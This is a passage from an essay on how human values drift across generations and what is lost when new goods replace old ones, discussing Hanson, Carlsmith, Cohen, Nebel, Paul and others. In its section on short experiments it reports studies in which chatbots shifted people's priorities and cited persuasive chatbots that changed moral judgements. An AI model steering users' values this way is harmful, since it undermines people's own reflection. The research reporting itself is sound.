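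Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people often can't tell which of their aims are basic. For example, they may not know whether they want profits so that others will like them, or want to be liked so that they can make profits. He also described a ladder of abstraction. You might accept the loss of a song if people still liked hip hop, the loss of hip hop if they still liked music, and the loss of music if they still enjoyed something complex and difficult that allowed for skill and expression. He could find no principle for deciding where to stop.

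The choice of rung affects the verdict. Someone who values craft as such loses all 6 units in the three-good example, while someone who values skilled activity of any kind might find plenty of it in shared thought. Grace answered that people have reason to preserve whatever they value. That is true, but it doesn't help someone who isn't sure what they value. The post *Disentangling our terminal and instrumental values* argues that people tend to overstate how many of their aims are basic, and that even the wish to preserve one's values may have started as a means to something else. If so, some apparent losses will look smaller on reflection.

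In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse most of our values. He said that someone who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits would be content to stop once they learned there weren't any. Hanson listed changes that he thought many people from the past would resent, including less respect for elders and family lineage, more self-indulgence, and caring more about romance than family duty. He added that argument seldom changes values, and that mostly the world changes and people go along with it.

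If Hanson is right about that, much of the change we now welcome was drift. That alone wouldn't make the change bad, because people can reach better values by luck, just as they can reach a true belief by guessing. Drift gives us less reason to expect an improvement, but we still have to examine the new values to judge whether they are better.

### Progress and the passage of time

Calling any change of values progress can seem circular. Someone who welcomes the growing acceptance of homosexuality is judging the past by today's standards, so today comes out better. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky says he has heard this objection from two opposite camps. Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, care about those truths and not about what future people will think. Others consider morality so subjective that no change could improve it.

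Karnofsky's own view lies between these. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would conclude about his present choices after learning and reflecting more. Similarly, he thinks taste in art is subjective but would still mildly like to improve his own. By moral progress he means changes that the reader considers progress because they come closer to a truth, result from better knowledge and reasoning, or have some other good reason behind them, not merely because they happen later.

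This definition avoids circularity by letting readers sort the changes themselves, and a reader in 1958 would have sorted them differently. Karnofsky accepts that he has little to offer people who see his examples as random changes. For everyone else, he shifts the question from when a change happened to why.

Even people who are confident about past progress should be careful about assuming it will continue. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers the hope that future people will agree on the correct values and act on them. People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many apparently moral disputes are disagreements about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences. Forethought thinks this evidence supports only very limited kinds of convergence.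 Health helps with almost any aim, so people can agree that it is good and still want very different futures.

### Shaping what later people value

If drift can be a loss, one remedy is to influence what later people value. C. S. Lewis feared that this would be tyranny, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out his argument in an essay on Lewis's book *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis imagined a generation with the power to fix the values of everyone after it, and called the few who would wield that power the conditioners. Parents have always taught values to their children, but Lewis thought they passed on a morality that also bound the parents, like grown birds teaching young ones to fly. Conditioners who believed in no such morality would be more like poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

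Carlsmith thinks that Lewis confuses creating a person with altering one. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You can divert it to another button, which will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is glad to exist. Diverting the boulder overrides nobody's wishes, whereas breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain would override hers. Foreseeing that Bob will choose joy doesn't make him less free, since he still does the choosing. Most of our influence on distant generations affects which people will exist, so it is closer to creating Bob than to rewiring Alice. Carlsmith doesn't think this distinction removes every worry, since young children, for example, don't yet have settled values for a parent to respect.

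The distinction applies to unplanned changes too. Part of the rise in American approval of interracial marriage came from younger generations replacing older ones, which overrode nobody's values. A change of this kind can be a loss without wronging anyone. Someone who loves joy would think it a loss if Alice existed instead of Bob, even though Bob would not exist to be wronged.

Hanson raised fairness in the debate with Grace, asking why our descendants shouldn't choose what they become, as we do. He thought it would have been a mistake for people in 1960 to decide what all future computers could be like. Grace pointed out that people in 1960 did build the computers they wanted, and asked about delaying change to gain more control over it. Hanson doubted that a delay would matter in the long run. He would rather have descendants with very strange values spread across the galaxies than have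 a civilisation stay in the solar system and slowly decay because it controlled what its descendants became. But a society could guide some changes without stopping expansion, so his preference between these two futures doesn't show that all guidance is a mistake.

In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson said that worries like his depend little on how artificial our descendants are. A commenter on Grace's post *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* agrees, but adds that AI makes the matter urgent because it speeds up all change so much.

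### When every generation approves of the next step

Each generation can approve of the next one's values even when the changes add up to a society that the first generation would have rejected. Suppose each generation is happy for its children to give craft 0.1 less weight than it does, but would reject a society that gave craft more than 0.3 less. If craft starts with a weight of 1 and loses 0.1 at each step, it falls to zero in ten steps. Every generation approves of the step that follows it, but the first would have rejected every society from the fourth step onwards.

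The steps don't all have to point the same way. If each is 0.1 long and its direction is independent of the earlier ones, the typical distance from the start after n steps is about 0.1√n, which reaches 0.3 after nine steps. Human values can vary in so many respects that a society changing this way would probably never return near its starting point, though it probably would if only one or two values could change.

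The first generation's rejection of the distant society matters only if it would persist once that generation properly understood the society. Yudkowsky's Franklin is appalled at first, but might change his mind once somebody explains things to him. The worrying case is a first generation that understands the distant society on its own terms and still finds almost nothing there that it cares about.

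An AI system that faithfully did what people wanted wouldn't prevent this drift, because at every step it would be serving people who wanted the next change. It could even speed up the drift if technology made desires easy to edit, since people's values would shape what the AI did, and its actions would shape their values in turn. Freezing present values would stop the drift, but Americans who froze theirs in 1958 would have kept their disapproval of interracial marriage. A society could instead allow only the changes that earlier people would endorse after careful, informed reflection, but it would need some way to recognise those changes.

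### Telling improvement from drift

A record of people's preferences isn't enough, according to Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*. A ranking of options contains no reasons, so a model built from rankings treats the rejection of slavery as one more arbitrary shift in what people prefer. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which also represent how values are justified and how they relate to one another. They draw on two philosophical accounts of what makes a new value an improvement:

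- It corrects an error or omission in an old value.
- It is more comprehensive than two old values that conflict. Honesty and tact can conflict, for instance, and respect for the person you are talking to explains when each should come first.

By these tests, valuing craft less could be an improvement if people realised that they had valued it for the patience and attention it takes, and found that shared thought takes more of both. The change would be drift if craft had merely gone out of fashion.

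Edelman and colleagues let the person who holds a value, or their moral community, decide what counts as an error in it, which avoids imposing an outsider's morality. But the ninth generation then judges the ninth change, so a long series of apparent corrections might still lead to values the first generation would reject. A stricter test would require every correction to make sense to the first generation as well, but it would rule out insights that people can reach only in stages. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

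Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, put limits on the influence that an AI system may have over a person's preferences. They propose five:

- **Inner coherence.** The system mustn't create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end, the person mustn't be too dissatisfied with how things went.
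- **Bounded influence.** The system may move the person's preferences only so far from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system mustn't be expected to worsen factual errors that feed into preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

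Reflective endorsement doesn't solve the stepwise problem, because Kanwal and Tran assess it by the preferences the person ends up with. In the craft example, the last generation is content to have no craft, so the whole decline passes the test.

Bounded influence does better. It measures the gap between actual and baseline preferences at each moment, adds up the gaps, and limits the total. If we apply this to generations and the baseline weight of craft stays at 1, the first four gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. These total 1, so a limit of 1 would rule out the fifth step. But if the weight of craft would have fallen just as fast without the AI, every gap is zero and the limit never applies, because the rule restrains only the AI's influence and not drift from other causes.

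It can also block improvements. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, and that deciding which changes are improvements requires further moral commitments. Their framework makes those commitments explicit, but people still have to supply them.

### What short experiments can measure

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how steady moral preferences are by repeatedly asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as how many children depended on them and how many years of life they stood to gain. There were five sessions of 60 comparisons each, spread over up to two weeks. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled. The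 analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how closely the models' predictions matched on new cases. The match weakened only slightly as the time between sessions grew. The rank correlation was −0.12, so the time gap accounts for 1–2% of the variation in ranks.

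Some participants came to rely more heavily on the feature they thought most important, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or perhaps because they were tired. Anyone wanting an AI to follow their considered views would keep the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which it was from the choices alone. Edelman and colleagues found the same gap in preference models, and here it appears in real data. The instability also had practical effects, since AI models trained on the choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

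In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether talking to an AI changes which values people put first. They randomly assigned 200 American adults to four groups of 50. Three groups each discussed a dilemma with a different chatbot (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini), and the fourth read a fixed AI-written text about it. One dilemma was whether to move to another city for a better job when one's partner likes the current city. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. Participants wrote advice about a different dilemma before, during and after this stage, and each time completed a 19-item values questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6.

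Compared with readers of the fixed text, people who had talked to a chatbot shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal over social values, a small to medium effect (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The shift came mostly from giving more importance to things like personal success. Before adjusting for how highly each person rated everything, concern for others barely changed. By the next dilemma in the same session, the groups differed very little. The conversations took several minutes longer than the reading, which may explain part of the effect.

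Influence aimed at a particular change can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, designed to change people's values, that still had detectable effects four weeks later. They also cite five-minute chats with a persuasive chatbot that shifted moral judgements for two weeks.

We can't learn much from this about change over generations. Two weeks is about a 650th of a 25-year generation. A shift that fades before the next task can build up only if repeated conversations have some lasting effect. Neither experiment tested whether they do, so the fading doesn't show that a lifetime of such conversations would have no lasting effect.

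Values may also change in a way that these studies couldn't observe. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that conditions early in life shape people's core values, and that societies change as younger generations replace older ones. If he is right, researchers could follow the same adults for decades, find that hardly anyone had changed their mind, and miss most of the change in their society. They would need to compare people born at different times and ask for their reasons as well as their choices.

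## What is owed to goods that would be lost

Averaging the present and future weights in the three-good example gives a single verdict.

| | Friendship | Craft | Shared thought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weight | 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 | |
| Value in the present | 8 | 3.75 | 0 | 11.75 |
| Value in the future | 6 | 0 | 9 | 15 |

The future gains 9 points of shared thought and loses 5.75 points of friendship and craft, for a net gain of 3.25 points. In this sum, each point gained cancels a point lost.

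In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Philosophers call this conservatism about value. It has little to do with party politics, and Cohen was a socialist.

His main argument depends on a distinction between two ways of valuing a thing. If you value a statue only for its beauty, you should be glad to melt it down to make a slightly more beautiful one. If you value it as the particular statue it is, the better statue doesn't fully make up for its destruction. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's complaint that someone who gladly makes the swap treats the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value".

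Cohen gave two further grounds for the bias. One is personal value, which a thing has because of its relation to someone. For example, he was fond of an old pencil eraser that he didn't think especially valuable. The other is that people should accept some things as given and not reshape everything to suit themselves. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) quotes his example of a man who replaces his defective flesh bit by bit with perfect artificial parts. Cohen found this ghastly, though not everyone will.

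A large enough improvement can justify a replacement despite the bias, and Cohen held that justice always overrides it. He also acknowledged that conservatives give up some value in order to keep valuable things.

### Three versions of conservatism

Nebel separates three views that people often confuse. One is existential conservatism, Cohen's view that we have reason to preserve any existing thing that is valuable for its own sake. Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but he doubts that conservatism follows. Suppose you lose a dress that belonged to Princess Diana but acquire another that was also hers and is just as valuable. You can care about such dresses for their own sake and still have little to regret.

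Existential conservatism also protects too much. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, but nobody has reason to keep one when a more pleasant one is available. And once a good has been replaced, the view wrongly protects the replacement. If we found a valuable forgery of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* and could turn it into the original, Nebel thinks we should, but existential conservatism gives us a reason to keep the forgery and none to recover the original. By the same logic, once shared thought had replaced craft, existential conservatism would favor keeping shared thought over reviving craft.

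According to attitudinal conservatism, which Nebel attributes to Samuel Scheffler, we have reason to preserve something if we are attached to it and it is worth valuing. We can't yet be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist, which explains the bias towards existing things. This fits the forgery case well, because people may still be attached to the original and not yet to its substitute. But the view leaves out valuable things that nobody values, such as a great artwork no one appreciates or a wilderness no one has ever seen. It also implies that the reason to keep a craft ends when the last person who cares about it dies or loses interest. A society whose values were changing could therefore lose its reasons for preserving things while they still existed.

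Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) defends a version of this view anyway. He thinks attachment grows through familiarity and fades slowly after a loss, which fits how people feel about a demolished childhood home. He doesn't see remote wildernesses as a problem for the view, since few people feel any everyday urge to conserve them. But he accepts that someone can be attached to something that has never existed. If a woman has spent years designing her dream house, it would be better to give her that house than a slightly better one of a different design. So a person who had spent her life working towards shared thought would have a similar reason to favour the future.

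On Nebel's own proposal, object-affecting conservatism, we have reason to preserve something worth caring about for its own sake when its survival would be good *for it*. People are the clearest case. If someone dies and a happier person is created, the first person has lost years of life. Many philosophers hold that coming into existence can't be better for anyone than never existing, so on their view creating the second person doesn't offset that loss with a benefit to anyone. The proposal doesn't protect pleasures, because they are good for people but don't have a good of their own.

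This account explains the bias better than Cohen's does, but what it covers depends on which things can fare well or badly. Nebel is inclined to include artworks, friendships and ecosystems. If only sentient beings can fare well or badly, the account supports protecting quilters but not the practice of quilting.

Quigley adds that the principle doesn't clearly favour restoring what has been lost. Nebel imagines that All Souls College, Cohen's old Oxford college, has become a Christian rock record label and could now turn back. We would surely want it to, but perhaps only because the label is worse. If the new institution were just as worthy of care, its survival would be good for it too, and the principle wouldn't clearly favour the old one.

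### Mirrored Histories

Cohen's view is hard to test with cases about statues and colleges, because someone who simply weighs value may reach the same answers. In *Conservatism Reconsidered*, O'Brien (2021) argues that Cohen's own cases have this defect and offers another case, Mirrored Histories, which Quigley simplifies.

In one possible history, a valuable thing has always existed until it is destroyed. In another, the same thing comes into existence and lasts forever. The past and the future are both infinite, so the thing exists for as long in each history. To remove any selfish reason for choosing between them, suppose that the thing would exist throughout your conscious life either way, appearing just before you became conscious or vanishing just after you lost consciousness for good. The histories then differ in that one contains a destruction and the other a creation.

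If you prefer the history without the destruction, you seem to care about preserving the thing, not just about how much value there is. O'Brien claims only that the case supports Cohen for people who already share Cohen's attitude. Quigley considers someone who cares only about how long the thing exists, and so is indifferent between the histories. Cohen thought that everyone sane is conservative to some degree, but Quigley isn't sure this person's sanity is in question. He doubts that such an abstract preference between histories can explain how strongly people feel about real losses.

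History may explain more of those feelings. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their outcomes, can treat historical significance as part of what makes a thing valuable. In an example from Pugh and colleagues, Michelangelo could carve an Eve more beautiful than his David, but only by destroying the David to reuse its rare material. Most of us would want him to leave it alone. Now suppose there is enough material left over for the Eve, and as soon as he finishes it, he thinks of a better use for that piece. Destroying the new Eve seems much easier to accept. Both statues already exist, so the difference may be that people have admired the David for centuries.

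If that is the whole explanation, we can count a thing's history in the tally and weigh as usual. In the three-good example, the history of craft would have to raise its weight from 0.625 to about 1.17 to make the totals equal. That is a big increase, but not an absurd one for skills passed down through many generations.

In Mirrored Histories, though, the thing that is destroyed has an infinite past at every moment of its existence, while its twin starts with none. If age adds value, it favours the history that ends in destruction, so anyone who prefers the other history must have some further reason. Sass also thinks a consequentialist may leave something out, because we can seem to have more reason to preserve historic things than their value accounts for, perhaps because we owe respect to a heritage.

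### Losing touch with what we value

We could lose valuable things even if they survive, because a transformed future might change us so much that we stopped caring about them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses this possibility to argue against enhancements that would take our minds far beyond the human range. Davies (2016) sets out the argument in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* and notes its similarity to Cohen's.

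Agar begins with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace humans with emotionless "pod people". The pod people are content and glad to be rid of their feelings. Agar grants that being a pod person isn't objectively bad, but he thinks it would still be a mistake for a human to become one.

He then considers a couple. If only one enhances herself, their shared activities will bore her, and the relationship may come to resemble one between an adult and a child. If both enhance themselves, Agar expects their interests to diverge. Each might later find a better partner, but that is no comfort to two people who want each other. He also worries that they would never stop, since they would have the same reasons for each further enhancement. Children also outgrow much of what they cared about, but they eventually reach a long period of fairly stable adult interests.

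Davies doubts these predictions, arguing that Agar gives no positive reason to expect two people who enhance equally to grow apart. A music lover might abandon Bach for something too complex for us to imagine, but she would probably still love music, and so might her partner. Even unequal partners could share food, sex, travel and conversation, provided the cleverer one had other outlets. Davies also doubts that people would never stop enhancing, and compares endless enhancement to an infinitely long beach that gets slightly nicer the further you walk. Most people would still sit down somewhere, even though their choice of spot would be arbitrary.

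These replies do not fully remove the worry. Many people regard particular relationships as part of who they are, and a real risk of losing them is a reason against a change, though a strong enough benefit could outweigh it. Davies notes that this is awkward for Agar's position, because the threat arises only when the enhancement is radical, which is also when its benefits are likely to be largest.

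Agar has a different argument against stopping ageing. People who didn't age would have so much life to lose that ordinary outings would become too dangerous. Suppose a trip to the cinema carries a one-in-ten-million chance of death. For someone with 40 years left, the expected loss is about two minutes. For someone with 10,000 years left, it is almost nine hours, which is more than most films are worth. Davies replies that people seldom respond to small risks in this way, and that living longer wouldn't make them start. Even someone who did stay at home out of caution could still love the same people.

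Longer lives might even appeal to a conservative because, as Pugh and colleagues point out, ageing destroys memory, hearing and strength, which are existing things of value. Cohen wanted All Souls to keep its identity, but not to stay exactly the same, and the college has put in plumbing and electricity without becoming a different institution. So a conservative can't reject a very different future merely because it is different. They have to identify the features that make a human life or a friendship what it is, and ask whether those would survive.

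### Regret for a loss that was worth it

The Book of Job contains perhaps the oldest discussion of compensation for irreplaceable things. God lets Satan destroy Job's wealth and kill his children, and afterwards gives him twice as many animals as before and ten more children. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, thinks that Job still has reason to regret the deaths of his first children. Job has no such reason to regret losing the animals, at least if he valued them as wealth.

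Regret can be appropriate even when a change was right. Pugh and colleagues describe a family that could put down its old dog, Jessie, and accept a livelier puppy. If Jessie is only slow and arthritic, that would be a poor way to treat her. If she were blind, deaf and in pain, it might be the right decision, but on Cohen's view the family should still mourn her. In such cases conservatism changes how people should understand their decision but not what they should decide.

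This regret need not count as a further loss. In the averaged example, 5.75 points of friendship and craft are lost however large the gain is, and people can mourn them while agreeing that the future is better. Treating their regret as proof of an additional loss would require an argument that 5.75 was too low. But regret does matter in practice, because people who think the loss remains will keep looking for ways to preserve a little craft, which they would have no reason to do if they thought the gain had cancelled the loss.

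Conservatism has less clear implications for losses that nobody could have prevented. Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, notes that Cohen meant the bias to cover future things as well as present ones. If one thing will replace another whatever we do, the bias favors both. Bader infers that if it favors both equally, the bias itself gives no reason to regret the replacement. Yet people often mourn inevitable losses. Steven Strogatz could not have stopped AI from changing mathematics, but his grief for the old quest makes sense. Either such grief has other grounds, or Cohen's account of what we lose is incomplete.

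### The charge of status quo bias

People often prefer whatever they happen to have. In the standard experiments, which Nebel describes, one group chooses among several options, and other groups choose among the same options with one marked as the current arrangement. Far more people choose an option when it is marked this way. The effect appears even for car colours, where it is hard to believe that anything valuable is at stake. Conservatism about value may be the same habit, defended with philosophical arguments.

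In *The Reversal Test*, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) proposed a way to check. Nebel gives the test in a slightly generalised form:

1. Take a change that someone opposes, and identify the quantity it would alter. Bostrom and Ord's example is a technology that raises human intelligence.
2. Ask the same person about a change in the opposite direction, such as lowering human intelligence.
3. If they oppose that too, ask why the quantity can't be improved by moving it either way.
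4. If they have no good answer, suspect that they favour the present level only because it is the present level.

The test is based on the idea that a quantity could take many values, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were the best. It can mislead, and people can pass it by giving an ordinary reason to keep the current value. America might be better off with the metric system and still be right not to switch, because switching is expensive. Uncertainty about the alternative can also be a good reason not to change.

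Opponents of the three-good future may easily pass the test for craft. Someone who objects to craft falling from 6 to 0 might be delighted if it rose to 12, in which case the test gives no reason to suspect their objection. Shared thought is harder to test because there is none now to take away. We could treat it as one end of a scale of closeness between minds and ask whether people should understand each other less than they do. Most would say no, and anyone who also opposes more closeness would need to explain why.

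Nebel thinks conservatism can partly justify preferring our present level of intelligence. A large rise or a large fall in intelligence would damage existing things of value, such as our present ways of life. That is a reason to prefer the present level, and we have it only because that level is the present one. So a preference can show status quo bias, in that it depends on what we already have, and still be rational. He calls this a partial rescue, because the reasons for greater intelligence may be stronger.

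Conservatism doesn't justify every preference for the status quo. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, with new signs and new memories for every driver. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because Britain drives on it now, and the switch doesn't seem to destroy anything valuable. Nebel also warns that people can use conservatism to rationalise a preference they would have had anyway, especially when present arrangements are unjust, since injustice has no value to preserve.

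### Reversing the experience machine

A thought experiment shows how much the starting point can matter. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, without their knowing the experiences weren't real. Most people say they wouldn't plug in. Philosophers have often taken this as evidence that we care about more than how our lives feel, but it could also be evidence that people don't want to leave the lives they have.

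Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the question. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along by mistake, and to say whether they would stay or return to reality. He gave different groups different descriptions of the real life that awaited them.

| What participants heard about their real life | Would stay in the machine |
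|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They were prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco | 50% |

If a wish to live in reality explained nearly all the refusals in Nozick's version, far more of the participants who were told nothing about their real lives should have chosen to leave the machine. A love of pleasant experience doesn't explain why half of those offered a wealthy life in Monaco turned it down. A reluctance to leave the familiar fits both results, though the groups were small and some people may have doubted that wealth would make them happy.

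Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to remove the influence of the starting point. In a version of the thought experiment close to Nozick's, 84% of his participants chose reality. He then asked about a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and who had had most of his best experiences in the machine. Neither option was more familiar to the stranger, and the participants had nothing to lose. They split almost evenly on whether the machine or reality would be best for him.

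Much of the resistance to the machine therefore seems to come from the starting point or from the chooser's stake in the outcome. The experiments can't show whether that resistance is a mistake. A man who learns that his life is simulated may be devoted to the people he believes he has known, and on an attitudinal view that devotion could matter if its object is worth valuing. About half of Weijers's participants also favoured reality for the stranger even though it meant less pleasure, and attachment to the status quo doesn't explain their answer.

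### How much extra weight losses can bear

We can apply conservatism to the averaged verdict by multiplying every loss by a number k and leaving the gains unchanged. The move to the future is then worth 9 − 5.75k points, which equals the original lead of 3.25 when k is 1. The lead disappears when k reaches 9/5.75, or about 1.57, and above that the move makes things worse.

Cohen gave no figure for k. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated that people typically weigh losses of money about 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Someone who weighed losses of friendship and craft the same way would reject the future by nearly 4 points. But the estimate only describes how people tend to weigh losses, and Bostrom and Ord would consider that tendency a likely error.

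Agar's worry that enhancement would end existing friendships lowers the threshold for k. The table counts 6 of the 8 units of friendship as surviving. If enhancement instead ended every existing friendship and people then made new ones, all 8 units would count as losses and 6 new units would count as gains. Losses would total 11.75 points and gains 15, so a k of about 1.28 would cancel the lead. This applies only to changes within a lifetime, because over several centuries all present friendships will end anyway.

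The extra weight also moves to the replacement once the change has happened. Bader states Cohen's bias as the condition that we should replace x with y only if y's ordinary value exceeds x's by more than the extra value x has as an existing thing. Suppose a thing worth 10 has 3 points of extra value. A replacement worth 12 isn't good enough, but one worth 14 is. If somebody wrongly chooses the 12, it gains extra value by existing. If that is also 3 points, the option worth 14 is no longer good enough to replace it, so by this condition we should now keep the result of the mistake.

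Whole societies can get stuck in the same way. With k at 2.25, people in the present should refuse to move to the future. People in the future should also refuse to move back, since they would lose 9 points of shared thought to gain 5.75 of friendship and craft. Both groups use the same averaged weights and agree on all the facts. Founders of a new society, who have nothing to lose yet, would choose the future by 15 to 11.75.

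Bader takes problems like these to show that we should protect existing things by respecting their status when we act, rather than by giving them extra value. On that view, the founders could be right about which society is better, and people in the present could still have reason not to bring it about. Nebel thinks it is harder to separate what is better from what we have reason to do, because doing what we have reason to do can itself make an outcome better. He imagines that you could save two drowning strangers only by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. He finds it plausible that the world in which you leave her the lifebuoy is better, although more people die in it, because you act rightly there. If preserving valuable things works the same way, a society that kept its crafts would be better in a way that the founders left out of their totals.

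## What new goods are worth

With the averaged weights, the three-good future scores 15, and 9 of those points come from shared thought. Those 9 points depend partly on the weight of 0.5 that people in the present give shared thought. They know friendship and craft from experience, but none of them has had their mind joined to someone else's, so it isn't obvious how they could have settled on 0.5 rather than 0.05 or 50.

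### Valuing an experience before having it

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot put a number on the value of some experiences before having them. Her example is the decision to have a first child. People usually decide by imagining what parenthood would be like for them and comparing that with a life without children. Under decision theory, they should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Paul accepts the theory but argues that people who have never had a child cannot supply the values.

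L. A. Paul borrows Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the physics of colour but not what it is like to see red, and nothing she has seen is similar enough for her to work it out. So she can't tell whether seeing red will delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. Someone who puts a value on such an experience in advance might guess right, but Paul thinks they have no rational basis for the guess.

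Her argument applies equally to turning down a new experience. A couple who stay childless because they imagine disliking parenthood are guessing too. Likewise, a society that rejected shared thought because it sounded horrible would be no more rational than one that chose it because it sounded wonderful.

Some decision rules work without probabilities. Maximin, for instance, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But Paul points out that these rules still need a value for each outcome. Someone deciding whether to have Vegemite for breakfast needs to know how delicious or how disgusting it might taste, not only that it could be either. Better forecasts don't supply these values. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) extends Paul's point to AI systems that rank people's possible futures, and argues that people can't learn from a ranking what it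 will mean to become the person who lives the predicted life.

The obvious reply is to ask people who have had the experience. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) argues that we can estimate the value of such experiences. In their mystery box case, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, everyone who looks inside has a good experience they can't describe, and it seems perfectly rational to look. Paul answers that someone who looks because others had a good experience isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience is like, and that people should assign the values themselves in such a personal decision. This looks like a retreat, since it allows that a choice based on other people's reports could be rational in some other way.

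Nobody has yet experienced shared thought, and the first reports of it would come from people whom the experience had changed. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Paul imagines Dracula offering you the chance to become a vampire, which all the vampires warmly recommend. They may be right, or the bite may have distorted their desires.

We could instead judge new goods by how earlier inventions turned out. According to the encyclopedia, Sarah Moss raised a problem with this kind of evidence in the case of childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one can't rely on the overall figure. Similarly, past inventions have mostly been tools, comforts and entertainments for ordinary human minds, so their record may be a poor guide to goods that change the mind.

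Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson replied to Paul in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), and Bykvist returned to the argument in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences* (2019). He compares Paul's cases with technological breakthroughs that we can't yet grasp but know could matter a great deal. If an experience has value for you because of how you respond to it, you only need evidence about whether you will like it and how much, not knowledge of what it is like. You may be very unsure, but decision theory is designed to handle uncertainty.

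Present people could reach their expected weight of 0.5 for shared thought by thinking it equally likely to deserve a weight of 0 or of 1. By present values, the future then has an expected score of 12 against the present's 14. The future would have the higher expected score if they thought the chance of a weight of 1 was more than two in three.

This works only if they can put sensible limits on the range. Paul denies that prospective parents can do so, and it is even harder for a good that nobody has tried. If present people also allowed a 1% chance that shared thought deserved a weight of 100, that chance would add about 12 points to the future's expected score and easily reverse the verdict. So Bykvist seems right that a rational choice is possible, but it may depend mostly on the possibilities with the least evidence.

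Paul proposes asking whether you want to *discover* what the new life is like. Bykvist thinks this curiosity is a fine reason to taste a durian when nothing else is at stake. It sounds frivolous as a reason to join a war. It would be an even worse reason to transform a society, because most of its members might not share the curiosity.

Sometimes we can choose a future rationally without knowing what its new goods are worth. The encyclopedia cites Rachel McKinnon's example of someone deciding whether to transition who is severely depressed and at risk of suicide. They may not know what life after transition will be like, but choosing it can still be rational because the alternative is so bad. Similarly, a future that ended a great deal of misery could be worth choosing for that reason alone.

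### How good the unknown could be

Joe Carlsmith thinks the range should extend much higher. He argues that people's best moments, of love, beauty or sudden clarity, show that life can be at least that good, but are nowhere near the limit. Small changes in brain chemistry already make an enormous difference to how life feels. The brain also runs on only about 20 watts, and its signals travel at a few hundred metres per second at most, far below what physics allows.

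He quotes a comparison by Nick Bostrom. If the great apes had debated whether to evolve into humans, they might have listed plenty of bananas among the advantages. They would have been right, but they would have overlooked music, mathematics and nearly everything else humans value.

The argument makes it plausible that experiences could be much better, but it doesn't establish how much better. A brain with ten times the power would not necessarily have experiences ten times as good. Carlsmith says that if he is wrong, it is probably because human values are too small, and we don't or can't care about things so far beyond what we have now. In that case, the apes listed bananas because bananas were what mattered to them, not because they lacked imagination.

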